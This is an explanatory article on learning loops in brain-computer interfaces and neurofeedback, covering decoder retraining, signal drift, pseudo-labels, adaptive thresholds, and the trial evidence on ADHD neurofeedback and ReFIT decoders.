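# Feedback loops in AI systems that learn from users' neural or physiological signals

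## What these systems measure, and the two loops they contain

A brain–computer interface records a person's brain activity and turns it into a command for a machine, such as moving a cursor or showing a word on a screen. Related devices do the same with the electrical activity of muscles, and others use heart rate or sweating to estimate how alert or stressed a person is. In 1969 the neuroscientist Eberhard Fetz showed that monkeys could learn to get food by raising the firing rate of single neurons in the motor cortex, the part of the brain that generates voluntary movement. Implants with many electrodes entered human trials in 2004, as Sorrell, Rule and O'Leary recount in *Brain–Machine Interfaces* (2021).

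Each of these systems contains a decoder, the model that turns recorded signals into a command, a word or an estimate of the user's state. The encoder is the user's own mapping from what they intend to the signals they produce. Intention here means what the user is trying to do at a given moment, and no sensor records it. Many decoders retrain on data from earlier use, which the decoder influenced because the user saw what it did and reacted. This loop can bring the system closer to what the user intends, move it further away, or change the user instead.

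### The signals

Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp, which cannot detect the faint signal of a single neuron. Schaeffer and Aksenova (2018) explain in *Data-Driven Transducer Design and Identification for Internally-Paced Motor Brain Computer Interfaces* that EEG mostly reflects the currents of large groups of neurons firing in step, several centimetres from the sensor. Blinks, a clenched jaw or a slipping cap easily obscure the brain's signal. EEG requires no surgery, but Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) describe non-invasive interfaces as sometimes too frustrating to use. Madduri, Burden and Orsborn (2023), in *Biosignal-based co-adaptive user-machine interfaces for motor control*, cite a study of 168 first-time EEG users in which 22% could not achieve efficient control, even though the decoder adapted to them.

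Implanted electrodes sit much closer to the neurons. A microelectrode array is a small grid of needles in the cortex, within micrometres of the cells. It picks up spikes, which are pulses of under five milliseconds from single neurons, and slower voltages that many nearby cells produce together. Other implants lie on the surface of the brain or inside a blood vessel. The blood-vessel type is easier to implant but gives a weaker, less specific signal, according to *From Neurons to Conversation* (Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues, 2026). Much of the noise in an array's recordings is the overlapping activity of other nearby neurons. The shape of a recorded spike depends on where the electrode sits relative to the cell, so a slight movement can distort a neuron's signal or lose it. Sorrell and colleagues note that such movement affects averages over many neurons less than signals from identified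 cells.

Electromyography (EMG) records the electrical activity of muscles, usually through the skin. One nerve impulse activates many muscle fibres, so the muscle amplifies the nerve signal, and EMG is generally stronger than EEG. The recording is still noisy because signals from neighbouring muscles blend together, fatigue and sweat alter it, and a wristband that rotates slightly sits over different muscle. EMG also needs a working path from brain to muscle, but that path can survive a severe injury. *MyoGestic*, a framework for EMG decoding, obtained several distinct control signals from each of four people with spinal cord injuries and three with amputations, in under ten minutes per person.

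Heart rate and skin conductance reveal much less about any particular intention. Both depend on the autonomic nervous system, which regulates the body without deliberate control. Its sympathetic branch speeds up the heart and drives the sweat glands, which make skin conduct better, while its parasympathetic branch slows the heart. The two measures therefore track arousal but don't identify its cause, since climbing stairs, drinking coffee, sitting in a warm room and being frightened can all produce similar readings. They are also slow. Skin conductance, for example, typically begins to rise a second or more after the event that triggers it. Arm movement also disturbs sensors on the wrist. Systems that use these measures mostly estimate a state such as stress, and there is no on-screen target to check that estimate against.

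### One cursor movement, and one retraining step

*UW research team applies game theory to create a new framework* (Gillam, 2026) describes a University of Washington set-up in which a person with a strip of EMG electrodes on the forearm tries to move a cursor to a target. The person looks at the target and cursor and tenses some forearm muscles. The electrodes pick up the muscle activity, a processor cleans the signal, and the decoder converts it into a cursor velocity. The software adds up these velocities to get a position and redraws the cursor. If the person sees the cursor heading too high, they tense differently, and the cycle begins again.

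That fast cycle is the control loop. Sorrell and colleagues describe it in terms of control engineering, where a controller steers a system called the "plant". Engineers normally design a controller for a given plant, but here the controller is the user's brain, so they can design only the interface and the plant. The user also relies mostly on vision, without the quick feedback that muscles and joints give about a real arm. Showing errors quickly so that the user can correct them therefore often helps more than having the decoder filter them out.

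Madduri (2024), in *Modeling and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces*, reduces the loop to two equations:

u = Eτ

y = Du

The Greek letter τ (tau) stands for the target, u for the user's signals and y for the output, here the cursor's position. E is the encoder and D is the decoder. With N electrodes and a flat screen, u is a list of N numbers, E is a matrix with N rows and two columns, and D is a matrix with two rows and N columns. Substituting the first equation into the second gives y = DEτ. The task error is the squared distance between target and cursor, ‖τ − y‖². It is zero for every target only when DE is the identity matrix, so that the decoder exactly undoes the encoder.

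The model is crude. It treats each target as a single step and includes all the corrections along the way in E. Its decoder outputs a position, whereas the laboratory's decoder outputs a velocity. But the model keeps the user's part and the machine's part separate, which matters more here.

The learning loop is the slower cycle, in which data recorded during use change the next decoder. The system stores u while the person works. To retrain, it must pair each stretch of u with a label, a record of what the person was trying to do. In a calibration task, the software places the target, so τ is known. The system fits a new D that would have mapped the stored signals as closely as possible to their labels, and installs it. The person starts using the new D at the next movement and adjusts to it, which produces the data for the following retraining. In ordinary use nobody places the target, so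 the label has to be inferred or supplied by the user. De Santis and Mussa-Ivaldi (2020) point out in *Guiding functional reorganization of motor redundancy using a body-machine interface* that such retraining may not be feasible where no reasonable estimate of the user's goal exists.

*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes T15, a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling muscles. He has 256 electrodes in the speech area of his motor cortex. When he tries to speak, the system displays text, which he rates as correct, one word wrong, mostly correct or incorrect. Each new sentence has a 67% chance of joining the training data, and the system sets aside the rest for testing. It then trains in short bursts on sentences from the current day and three random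 earlier days, and keeps the update only if it performs better on the test sentences.

For the longer training runs between sessions, the researchers used prompted sentences and T15's own sentences that he had confirmed were decoded correctly. This keeps wrong labels out of the training data, but it also means that these runs never include the correct versions of sentences that the decoder got wrong and he left unconfirmed.

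### Why one round of training is rarely enough

Signal drift is a change over time in the signals recorded when a user has the same intention. It happens partly because electrodes shift and tissue changes, and partly because individual neurons can change roles over days and weeks even while behaviour stays the same, though perhaps more slowly in motor areas than elsewhere. Madduri and colleagues cite recordings that drifted within minutes. Users also change how they produce the signals. T15 began by attempting to speak aloud and over the months moved to mouthing words, which he found less tiring.

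It is less settled than this list suggests how much an implant's signals drift. Card and colleagues measured how strongly speech changed the activity at each electrode on each day, then compared days by cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two patterns have the same shape. The similarity stayed above 0.6 on three of the four arrays, even between days more than 18 months apart. The fourth array had little speech-related activity from the start. This is good stability for a chronic implant, but broadly similar patterns can still differ in the details a decoder relies on. T15's decoder also kept retraining throughout, so we can't infer from his results how well a frozen decoder would have worked.

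Even without drift, the signals recorded during calibration can differ from those in live use. Engineers often collect calibration data in "open loop", meaning that the person imagines or attempts a movement on cue and sees no result. Once the decoder is live, the person reacts to its errors, and the signals change. Schaeffer and Aksenova report that performance regularly drops when an open-loop decoder goes into live use. Sorrell and colleagues reproduce a simulation of reaching movements in which mean movement time was 9.17 seconds after open-loop calibration, 6.39 seconds after recalibration on live data, and 4.89 seconds with the best possible settings. Retraining closed about two thirds of the gap between open-loop calibration and the best settings before improvement stalled.

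In principle, a decoder may need training only once if the user learns to adapt to it. Madduri and colleagues recount that, with stable recordings and a fixed decoder, users improve with practice and recover their skill quickly each day. Merel, Pianto and colleagues (2015) argued in *Encoder-Decoder Optimization for Brain-Computer Interfaces* that, under the assumptions of their mathematical framework, joint adaptation cannot beat the best fixed decoder combined with optimal learning by the user. But these results depend on stable signals or an ideal initial decoder, which are seldom available in practice. Relying on the user to adapt may also require hours or days of practice.

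### Three outcomes behind one accuracy figure

A calculation with the same cursor shows why it matters who makes up the difference. Suppose there is one electrode and one direction, and the user wants to reach an icon 10 cm to the right. With E = 2 and D = 0.5, the signal is 20 and the cursor stops at 10 cm. Then the electrode slips and E falls to 1.6. The user has done nothing, but E combines the effects of the person and the sensor, and the equations don't separate them. The same intention now produces a signal of 16, and the cursor stops at 8 cm.

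| What happens next | E | D | Cursor stops at | True error | Error in the system's log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The decoder retrains with the intended icon as label | 1.6 | 0.625 | 10 cm | 0 cm | 0 cm |
| The decoder retrains with a different icon, at 7 cm, as label | 1.6 | 0.4375 | 7 cm | 3 cm | 0 cm |
| The user tenses harder and the decoder stays as it was | 2 | 0.5 | 10 cm | 0 cm | 0 cm |

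In the first row, the system comes to match the user's intention. The second row shows drift from intent, a growing disagreement between what the system does and what the user intends. The cursor stopped at 8 cm, so the software took the nearest icon, at 7 cm, to be the target. A label that the system infers without the user's confirmation is called a pseudo-label. Retraining on this one raised the true error from 2 cm to 3 cm, but the log shows a perfect score. In the third row, the user has adapted to the system and now works 25% harder for the same result. This is an induced change, meaning that the system's own outputs caused it. It isn't necessarily harmful, since all skill with a tool involves something like it, but it looks the same in the log as an improvement in the decoder.

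Real systems mix these outcomes, and with many electrodes, countless pairs of E and D give the same product DE. Finding out whether E or D changed therefore requires estimating them separately. Detecting the second outcome also requires information about τ that does not come from the decoder.

T15's results show how much an accuracy figure depends on that source. In prompted tests of silent speech, where the screen supplied the intended sentence, the decoder got 96.5% of words right. At that rate, if errors were independent, about two thirds of sentences of his average length of about eleven words would be entirely correct. In his own conversations, where only he knew what he meant, he rated 53.3% of sentences as correct at the first attempt. Fatigue, topic, earlier versions of the decoder and his strict ratings may explain the gap, so it doesn't prove drift. But it does show that a test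 with known targets can overstate a system's accuracy in daily use, where the targets are unknown.

His switch to silent speech shows the opposite. When he attempted to speak aloud, the system reached over 99% word accuracy at about 31 words per minute, compared with 96.5% at about 50 words per minute for silent speech. Silent speech was less accurate but faster and less tiring, and he chose it.

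### Where such systems are in use in 2026

Consumers can now buy EMG wristbands. Meta began selling its Neural Band with its Ray-Ban Display glasses on 30 September 2025, from $799 for the pair. Wearers control the glasses with small hand movements and can write short messages with a finger. Digital Trends' *Meta's Ray-Ban Display now types messages from your finger movements* reported in May 2026 that every owner now had the writing feature, and Android Authority's *Meta Ray-Ban smart glasses are getting smarter* (2026) described a July update that improved it. Gillam also lists the Mudra Band for the Apple Watch, and EEG headbands such as Muse and Neurosity Crown, which people use to improve their mental focus.

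Implants are still used only by patients with paralysis. Synchron's Stentrode, which sits in a blood vessel, and Neuralink's device, which has flexible threads in the cortex, let people operate computers. T15's implant is part of BrainGate2, a long-running clinical trial. By the time of the report, he had used it at home for more than 3,800 hours, on 444 of 653 days.

His system is also the clearest case of one that updates during use. The speech decoder retrains in the background as he talks. The cursor decoder starts each day with a short calibration. At first, he gained control after two minutes on average, and this fell to 0.8 minutes after a neural network replaced the linear model. The University of Washington's forearm decoder also adapts while a participant uses it, but in a laboratory. It is unclear whether the wristbands and headbands adapt during use. A software release that improves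 handwriting for every owner is different from a decoder that refits itself to one person's wrist, but it can still close a wider learning loop if the company trained it on recordings from people who had already adapted to the previous version.

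## How neurofeedback teaches people to change their own signals

If the decoder never changes, only the user can learn. In the cursor equations, D stays constant, so any improvement in DE has to come from E. Neurofeedback works this way. The system shows people a measure of their own brain activity, or rewards them when that measure moves in a chosen direction, and they learn to change it. Often there is no cursor to steer, because the goal is to change the signal itself.

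### Rewarding a single neuron

Neurofeedback comes from operant conditioning, in which an animal learns to repeat behavior that has been rewarded. The behavior is usually visible, such as pressing a lever, but in Fetz's *Operant conditioning of cortical unit activity* (1969), monkeys earned food for increasing the firing rate of a single neuron. They could usually also hear or see a signal that tracked the firing. After several training sessions, they could raise a newly isolated neuron's firing rate to 50 to 500% above its level before the rewards began.

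"Newly isolated" means that the electrode had only just picked up the cell, so the monkey had never practised with it. The monkey had apparently learned a general way to find what changed the signal. Fetz compared the rewarded periods with periods when the monkey got neither food nor clicks, according to the review *Volitional enhancement of firing synchrony and oscillation by neuronal operant conditioning*.

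*Recruitment and Differential Firing Patterns of Single Units During Conditioning* reports that monkeys learned to raise the firing rate of one neuron while lowering that of another at the same electrode. General excitement does not easily explain this, because it should push both rates the same way. Muscle activity is harder to rule out. Neurons in the motor cortex help to drive the arm, so tensing the arm may be the easiest way to fire one. Fetz and Finocchio (1972), in *Operant conditioning of isolated activity*, therefore recorded four arm muscles together with the neuron. They averaged 50 to 150 examples of each rewarded pattern over the two seconds around the delivery of food, to see which muscles were active when the neuron fired.

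Training in people began with electrodes on the scalp. In the 1960s Joe Kamiya, a psychologist in San Francisco, played his subjects a sound or showed them a light whenever their EEG contained alpha waves, a rhythm of about 8 to 13 cycles per second (Hz). They learned to control the rhythm. Most said they did it by imagining things, and *Your Thoughts are (were) Free!* notes that what they imagined varied from person to person.

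### One session, step by step

In *A double‐blind randomized controlled trial of personalized upper‐alpha neurofeedback in children*, Wang, Hui and colleagues (2026) trained children aged 6 to 12 in Hong Kong who had attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), a condition of lasting and impairing inattention, restlessness or impulsiveness. Each child wore an EEG cap and tried to make an animated aeroplane fly across the screen.

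The software first has to reduce the EEG to one number, called the feature. Here the feature was the power of the faster alpha rhythms divided by the power of slower rhythms, measured at one electrode towards the back of the head. Because these rhythms differ between children and from day to day, the software located each child's alpha peak before every session. For a child with a peak at 9 Hz, it would have divided the power between 9 and 11 Hz by the power between 3 and 8 Hz.

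The next component is a threshold, the value that the feature must pass to earn a reward. The software took the first threshold from a recording of the child at rest. Each time the plane crossed the screen, the software set a new threshold based on how the child had done on that crossing. The reward was the plane's forward movement, which was faster when the ratio was higher.

The feedback arrived late because each value of the ratio summarised four seconds of EEG, and a new value came every two seconds. If a child tried something for one second, the plane's response mixed that second with three seconds of whatever else the child had been doing, which made it harder to work out what had earned the reward.

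Repetition makes up for some of this. Each child had eight sessions in four weeks, and each session included about 30 to 40 minutes of active training, in runs of 8 to 10 minutes. At one update every two seconds, that comes to roughly 7,000 to 10,000 pieces of feedback per child.

Nobody can tell the child exactly what to do, because nobody knows which thought or effort produces the desired rhythm in that particular brain. *Neurofeedback for Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder*, a 2025 review by Westwood, Aggensteiner and colleagues, mentions two theories of how the learning happens. It may be conditioning, which doesn't require the child to understand anything, or the child may be deliberately learning a skill.

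### Adaptive thresholds and the success rate

A threshold that follows the child's performance keeps the target from being so high that the plane never moves and the child gives up, or so low that everything earns a reward and there is nothing to learn from. But a moving threshold also makes the success rate almost useless as evidence of learning.

Suppose a system rewards any value that would fall in the top 30% of the last minute's values. Three children begin with an average ratio of 1.0, and their values scatter around it in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2, so each child's threshold starts at 1.10. By the end of training, one child's average has risen to 1.5, another's is still 1.0, and the third's has fallen to 0.7.

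| Average ratio at the end | Adaptive threshold at the end | Rewarded with the adaptive threshold | Rewarded if the threshold had stayed at 1.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.60 | 30% | 98% |
| 1.0 | 1.10 | 30% | 30% |
| 0.7 | 0.80 | 30% | 2% |

All three children see the plane move equally often, including the one whose signal went the wrong way. The rate shifts a little while a signal is changing, because the threshold lags behind it. If the first child's signal took eight minutes to rise, about 36% of values would earn a reward during that time. The rate would return to 30% once the signal levelled off.

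To detect learning, researchers have to measure the feature itself and compare it with a fixed reference. Wang and colleagues measured the ratio, and by their definition 21 of the 26 children who received real feedback (81%) learned to raise it. In a sham group, the plane followed a recording of another child's EEG instead of the child's own. Everything else was the same, including the game, the encouragement and the rewards. Eight of those 22 children (36%) also met the definition of a learner. A signal can evidently rise for reasons unrelated to the feedback, perhaps because children grow calmer or more bored over the sessions, so the evidence for learning is the difference between the two groups.

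### What monkeys learn with a fixed decoder

Implants allow a cleaner test because the experimenter knows exactly which neurons move the cursor and by how much. Ganguly and Carmena (2009), in *Emergence of a Stable Cortical Map for Neuroprosthetic Control*, trained a decoder on two monkeys' arm movements and then kept it fixed for up to 19 days. They selected neurons whose recordings stayed stable throughout, 15 in one monkey and 10 in the other. Earlier experiments had usually changed the decoder, the neurons or both from day to day, so the animals may have had to relearn the task each day.

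Only the monkey was changing, yet performance rose day by day and the cursor's paths became more direct. In the 19-day experiment, performance levelled off after day 8, and from then on the monkey was accurate within the first five minutes of a session. Between days 9 and 19, 14 of the 15 neurons showed no significant change in preferred direction, the direction of movement for which a neuron fires most. The monkey was using nearly all of the neurons, since accuracy fell by more than half when the researchers disconnected three at random.

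Ganguly and Carmena then shuffled the decoder's weights among a new set of 41 neurons, so it could no longer predict arm movements. The monkey still learned to use the decoder, and it completed 94% of trials correctly from the third to the eighth day.

The equations from the cursor example suggest why this is possible. With 15 neurons and a flat screen, E contains 30 numbers, but requiring DE to be the identity matrix gives only four equations, which leaves 26 numbers free. Shuffling the decoder's weights changes which encoders would work, but there are ordinarily just as many of them. (The real decoder was more complicated because it produced joint angles from the last second of firing.) A fixed decoder therefore does not have to resemble the body's own arrangement if the brain can find one of the many encoders that fit it.

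Retraining the decoder disrupted performance. The new version predicted arm movements about as well as the old one but gave individual neurons somewhat different weights. When the researchers swapped it in without warning, performance dropped, and it recovered quickly when they put the old one back. When they retrained the decoder every day, performance was more variable and no stable pattern emerged during the experiment. A monkey could, however, use two decoders without confusing them if each stayed constant and had its own target colour. After four days of practice with a second decoder, it succeeded on 97.5% of trials with that one and 99% with the old one.

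In a commentary on the paper, Lebedev (2017) accepts that the monkeys learned but doubts the paper's conclusions about their neurons. He argues that the decoder itself partly determines a neuron's preferred direction. If a neuron's weight pushes the cursor to the right, the cursor will tend to go right whenever that neuron fires more. The neuron will then appear to "prefer" rightward movement even if its firing is meaningless. Preferred directions can still change under a fixed decoder, but this may only mean that neurons have become more or less correlated with one another, or that their average firing rates have drifted. The analysis also used windows of 200 milliseconds or two seconds, neither of which matched the decoder's ten steps of 100 milliseconds.

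Lebedev adds that the monkeys may have driven the cursor by pressing against the arm restraint in different directions. Ganguly and Carmena reported that the arm did not move, and they recorded muscle activity in some sessions, but Lebedev found no evidence in the paper that the muscles weren't pushing. The monkeys' success with the shuffled decoder doesn't rule this out, since a monkey could learn which way to push for each target. These objections don't undermine the practical finding that a user can build a lasting skill with a constant decoder and loses some of it when the decoder changes.

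### What they cannot learn in an afternoon

A brain can learn to use a shuffled decoder, but Sadtler, Quick and colleagues (2014), in *Neural constraints on learning*, found a limit to the mappings it can learn. They recorded 85 to 91 signals from the motor cortex of each of two monkeys, and these signals did not vary independently. Neurons share inputs and inhibit one another, so the activity of some rises together, while that of others moves in opposite directions. About ten underlying patterns accounted for most of this shared variation. The researchers call the set of possible combinations of these patterns the intrinsic manifold.

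Suppose the activity of two neurons always rises and falls together. A decoder that moves the cursor according to their sum gives the user full control. If the experimenter reverses this decoder, so that a high sum moves the cursor left instead of right, it stays within the manifold, and the user can make the same patterns for the opposite targets. A decoder that uses the difference between the two neurons lies outside the manifold. The cursor then hardly moves, and the user can control it only by making the neurons fire separately.

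Each day the monkeys first used an easy decoder for 250 or 400 trials. The researchers then switched, without warning, to a decoder either inside or outside the manifold for another 400 or 600 trials. In an account from the US child-health institute NICHD, Sadtler compared the experience to using a computer mouse that someone has turned upside down in your hand. The monkeys generally regained good control in the 42 sessions with decoders inside the manifold, but mostly did not in the 54 sessions with decoders outside it. When the easy decoder returned, performance briefly suffered after the inside decoders but not after the outside ones, as expected if the monkeys had adapted only to the inside decoders.

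To guard against the outside decoders simply being worse, Sadtler and colleagues chose the two sets so that they hurt performance equally at first and required similar changes in the preferred directions of individual neurons. They also checked that the monkeys' hands barely moved in either condition. *Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits* finds a similar asymmetry in a simulated network, but there the changes within the manifold did no harm even at first, so the network had an easier task than the monkeys did.

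The limit applies to a few hours of practice. *Neural Plasticity in Sensorimotor Brain–Machine Interfaces* (Dadarlat, Canfield and Orsborn, 2023) reviews later work in which animals did learn such mappings over several days and produced new patterns of activity. Ganguly and Carmena's shuffled decoder also took days to learn. Fast learning takes tens to hundreds of trials and seems to consist largely of re-aiming, in which the user keeps the same patterns but changes which one goes with which target.

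During slow learning, which takes days, changes concentrate in the neurons that the decoder reads and spare others right beside them. The brain somehow identifies which cells cause the errors, a problem known as credit assignment, and may need sleep to do so. Slow learning also needs regions that the decoder never reads, since blocking plasticity in the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, can abolish learning of a decoder driven by the motor cortex. Not every region supports both fast and slow learning. People and animals struggle with decoders that read the posterior parietal cortex, an area involved in planning movements, if re-aiming alone cannot solve the task.

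This suggests that a single neurofeedback session can mostly teach people to select a state they can already produce. It is harder to determine whether a child who rarely shows a certain rhythm can learn to produce it at will, and a few failed sessions aren't enough to rule it out.

### Decoded neurofeedback

The feature can be more complex than a firing rate or a rhythm. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen that follow brain activity by a few seconds. Sitaram, Caria and colleagues (2007) described in *fMRI Brain-Computer Interface* how people could use fMRI to control the activity of chosen brain regions. Decoded neurofeedback uses a decoder to identify a particular pattern of activity within a region and rewards people for producing it.

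Shibata, Watanabe and colleagues introduced the method in 2011, in *Perceptual Learning Incepted by Decoded fMRI Neurofeedback Without Stimulus Presentation*. They first showed people striped patterns tilted at three angles and trained a decoder to identify the angle from activity in the early visual cortex, then kept the decoder fixed. On later days the participants saw a disc instead of stripes and tried to make it bigger by whatever mental effort they liked. The disc's size depended on how closely their brain activity matched the response to one of the three angles, as measured by the decoder. Participants earned more money for a bigger disc.

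Afterwards the participants were better at recognising stripes at the trained angle than at the others. They couldn't say what the disc had stood for, and when asked to guess the angle they did no better than chance. Expectation is therefore a poor explanation, since people who don't know which angle is being trained have no reason to try harder with it. Showing that someone was completely unaware is harder, because the result depends on what the experimenters asked and when. The study was also small. Still, it shows that neurofeedback can cause a change people haven't specifically agreed to, since the participants had agreed to enlarge a disc and the training altered their perception.

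### When muscles or expectations earn the reward

Neurofeedback rewards are based only on the measured feature of the signal, so they reinforce anything that changes that feature in the right direction. The most common form of neurofeedback for ADHD trains two EEG rhythms, theta (4 to 7 Hz) and beta (13 to 30 Hz). Children with ADHD often have a high ratio of theta to beta, and the training rewards them for lowering it. But much of the muscle activity that contaminates EEG is at beta frequencies and above, so a child could also lower the measured ratio by tensing their muscles.

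Suppose a child's theta power is 20 units and beta power is 4, a ratio of 5. The child clenches their jaw, and muscle activity adds 2 units in the beta range. The ratio falls to 20/6, or about 3.3, and the system delivers its reward although the brain's rhythms have not changed. If the child notices that clenching brings the reward, even without putting it into words, the training will strengthen jaw clenching while the logged ratio moves steadily towards normal.

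Software can filter out some of this. Wang and colleagues cleaned each stretch of EEG before computing the ratio. They also measured muscle activity in the face and neck and used it to move the plane up and down, so muscle tension had a visible effect separate from the forward movement that the EEG controlled. Filters are imperfect, though, and over thousands of attempts a learner may find what they miss.

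Expectation affects the outcome more than it affects the EEG feature being trained. A family that attends dozens of sessions, with electrodes and an attentive trainer, has good reason to hope for improvement. The child may sit more still and try harder, which also changes the EEG, and parents may then rate the child's behaviour more favourably. A sham group is meant to have the same hopes, which works only if nobody can tell which group they are in.

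The trials take care to ensure this. In Wang and colleagues' study, software assigned the children to groups without revealing the assignments to staff or families. Afterwards, 27 of 48 caregivers guessed the assignment correctly, not significantly more than expected by chance. The National Elf Service's *Neurofeedback for adults with ADHD* describes a trial in which researchers told participants they would get either neurofeedback or a form of psychotherapy. The researchers didn't mention that some of the neurofeedback was a sham, so participants had less reason to wonder whether theirs was real.

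### The dispute over ADHD

ADHD has been the main clinical test of neurofeedback for decades. In *Double-Blind Placebo-Controlled Randomized Clinical Trial of Neurofeedback for Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder*, the Neurofeedback Collaborative Group (2021) randomised 144 children aged 7 to 10 with moderate or severe ADHD. All had a theta/beta ratio of at least 4.5, so they all had the signal pattern that the training targeted. Two dropped out early, leaving 84 children in real training and 58 in the control group, with 38 sessions planned for each child.

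The control children played the same games, but their rewards depended on another child's recorded EEG. The researchers added each child's own artefacts to that recording, which made the sham convincing because the display still reacted when the child blinked or moved. Both groups also had artefacts in their feedback as a result, so the comparison isolated the effect of rewarding the child's own brain rhythms.

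The trial found no specific effect of the training, either at the end of treatment or 13 months after the start. But at the 13-month follow-up, children who had received neurofeedback needed significantly less medication (p = 0.012). Eugene Arnold, one of the investigators, pointed out in Medical Xpress' *Benefits of neurofeedback for those with ADHD mainly due to unexpected factors* (2021) that the group had predicted this, and that a lower dose could help children who suffer side effects. *Neurofeedback for Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder* (2023), the group's follow-up 25 months after the start, reported that 38.6% of the neurofeedback group and 57.1% of the controls needed medication, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059). The difference may be real, but it is odd that the training would reduce the need for medication without a detectable effect on symptoms.

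Westwood and colleagues pooled 38 randomised trials with 2,472 participants. They expressed results as a standardised mean difference, which is the extra improvement in the treated group divided by the standard deviation of the scores at the start. Their main analysis used only ratings from people who probably or certainly did not know who had received neurofeedback. Twenty trials with 1,207 participants had such ratings, and the difference was 0.04, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.18. On a symptom scale with a standard deviation of 10 points, a difference of 0.04 is 0.4 points.

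People close to the treatment have rated its benefits much higher. In the same group's 2013 analysis, the difference was 0.59 when rated by those most involved in the treatment, often parents, and 0.29 when rated by people who were probably blinded. The gap remained in 2016. But in the 2021 trial, where parents were also blinded, Medical Xpress reports that they saw no more advantage for neurofeedback than teachers did. This suggests that the earlier gap came from parents' expectations, rather than from real changes they noticed because they see more of their children than teachers do.

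Defenders of neurofeedback reply that such averages mix good training with bad. Bussalb, Congedo and colleagues (2019), in *Clinical and Experimental Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Neurofeedback in ADHD*, note that successive meta-analyses have contradicted one another, which they attribute partly to large differences in technique and method between trials. Arns, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *Neurofeedback and Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity-Disorder (ADHD) in Children*, set out which protocols count as established, or "standard". Several of the Arns group work for neurofeedback organisations, and Bussalb is affiliated with a company, Mensia Technologies, which is a reason to check their arguments but not to dismiss them. Defenders also complain that in many trials few participants learned to change their EEG at all, so those trials provide little evidence about the effects of changing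 it.

Westwood and colleagues checked both points. In the nine trials that used standard protocols, with 681 participants, probably blinded raters reported an improvement of 0.21 (0.02 to 0.40). The defenders can fairly cite this as support, but the effect is small and did not appear when the researchers analysed inattention and hyperactivity separately. The result in trials that had demonstrated learning was much the same as the overall result. Participants also became somewhat faster at processing information, by 0.35, but the interval only just excluded zero (0.01 to 0.69) and results varied between trials.

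Wang and colleagues designed their trial to meet the complaint about learning, and it did, since more than twice as large a share of children learned with real feedback as with the sham. But parents reported that symptoms fell by 0.88 standard deviations with real feedback and by 1.26 with the sham, a difference that was not significant. The children who received real feedback did improve their reaction times and their speed on a pegboard test with their non-preferred hand. With 48 children, the trial could reliably detect only a difference between the groups of about 0.83 standard deviations or more, so it can't exclude a moderate benefit. It also used only eight sessions of a newer protocol, and a defender of neurofeedback could ask for the same demonstration with 38 sessions of a standard one.

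So the weak step is probably from the EEG to the symptoms. Children can learn to move the signal, at least with a protocol fitted to their own rhythms, but blinded raters have not seen much improvement in their symptoms. Some of the improvement that families report may still be real, because regular practice at sitting still and concentrating, with an adult's encouragement, may help a child whatever signal controls the plane. The Neurofeedback Collaborative Group suggests an effect of this kind in its own trial. In seven direct comparisons with 417 participants in total, methylphenidate, a common stimulant, reduced symptoms by 0.68 more than neurofeedback did. The symptom ratings came from the people closest to the treatment, because too few of the trials had blinded ratings.

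## How a decoder infers what the user meant and retrains

In neurofeedback, only the user learns. In closed-loop decoder adaptation, the software also refits the decoder while the person is using it. Carmena explains in *Advances in Neuroprosthetic Learning and Control* (2013) that the aim is for the decoder to capture more accurately how the user's neural activity relates to their intended movements.

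When a task supplies the goal, retraining follows the steps in the cursor example, except that every moment of a movement needs its own label. The software labels each moment with the user's presumed intention, based on where the cursor and target were.

Retraining requires a presumption about the user's intended velocity because a target shows only where the user wants to end up. A cursor decoder produces a new velocity many times a second, and the target alone doesn't determine which velocity the user wanted, for example, a third of a second into the movement. Trials with known targets also take up the user's time. Bishop (2014) notes that researchers retrained almost all implanted decoders of the period every day on such trials, and that future users may resent a daily exercise that delays their use of the device.

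### ReFIT

The best-known rule for inferring what the user meant assumes that the user always means to move straight to the target. It comes from ReFIT (short for "recalibrated feedback intention-trained"), the method Gilja, Nuyujukian and colleagues presented in *A High-Performance Neural Prosthesis Enabled by Control Algorithm Design* (2012).

The experiment used two monkeys, each with 96 electrodes in the motor areas of the cortex. In the first stage, a monkey moved the cursor with its arm, and the software used the arm movements and neural activity to fit a Kalman filter, a decoder that combines a prediction from the cursor's recent motion with evidence from the latest neural signals. In the second stage, the monkey steered the cursor with that decoder, typically for about 500 targets. The software then relabelled the recording, keeping the cursor's speed at each moment but rotating its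 direction to point at the target. When the cursor was already on the target, the software set the velocity label to zero, because the monkey had to hold the cursor still there for half a second to earn its reward.

Suppose the target is directly to the right and the cursor is moving at 10 cm per second, but 30 degrees too high. The software changes the label to 10 cm per second directly to the right. It leaves the stored neural signals unchanged, so the new decoder learns to turn them into a rightward movement. The software uses the target's position only for this relabelling. The decoder doesn't receive it in live use, so it can't steer to the target by itself.

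In one typical run of sixteen movements, the monkey took 15.3 seconds with its arm, 16.9 seconds with ReFIT and 32.2 seconds with a standard Kalman filter. Across the test days, ReFIT cut the time to acquire a target by at least half and reached 75 to 85% of the arm's performance. Most of the gain came from stopping on the target. The standard filter brought the cursor there almost as quickly but often overshot, so the monkey needed several passes to settle. *Cortical Decoding of Individual Finger Group Motions Using ReFIT Kalman Filter* describes a similar improvement in two monkeys controlling virtual fingers. The fingers circled their targets less often after ReFIT training.

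Gilja and colleagues also changed the decoder, and both this change and the new labels contributed to the gain. Neural activity depends partly on where the cursor is, so ReFIT estimates this effect and removes it before decoding velocity. Performance held up over 280 experimental days, the last of them 4.4 years after implantation. But the researchers trained a new decoder each day, so, as with T15, the result doesn't show how long a single decoder would last.

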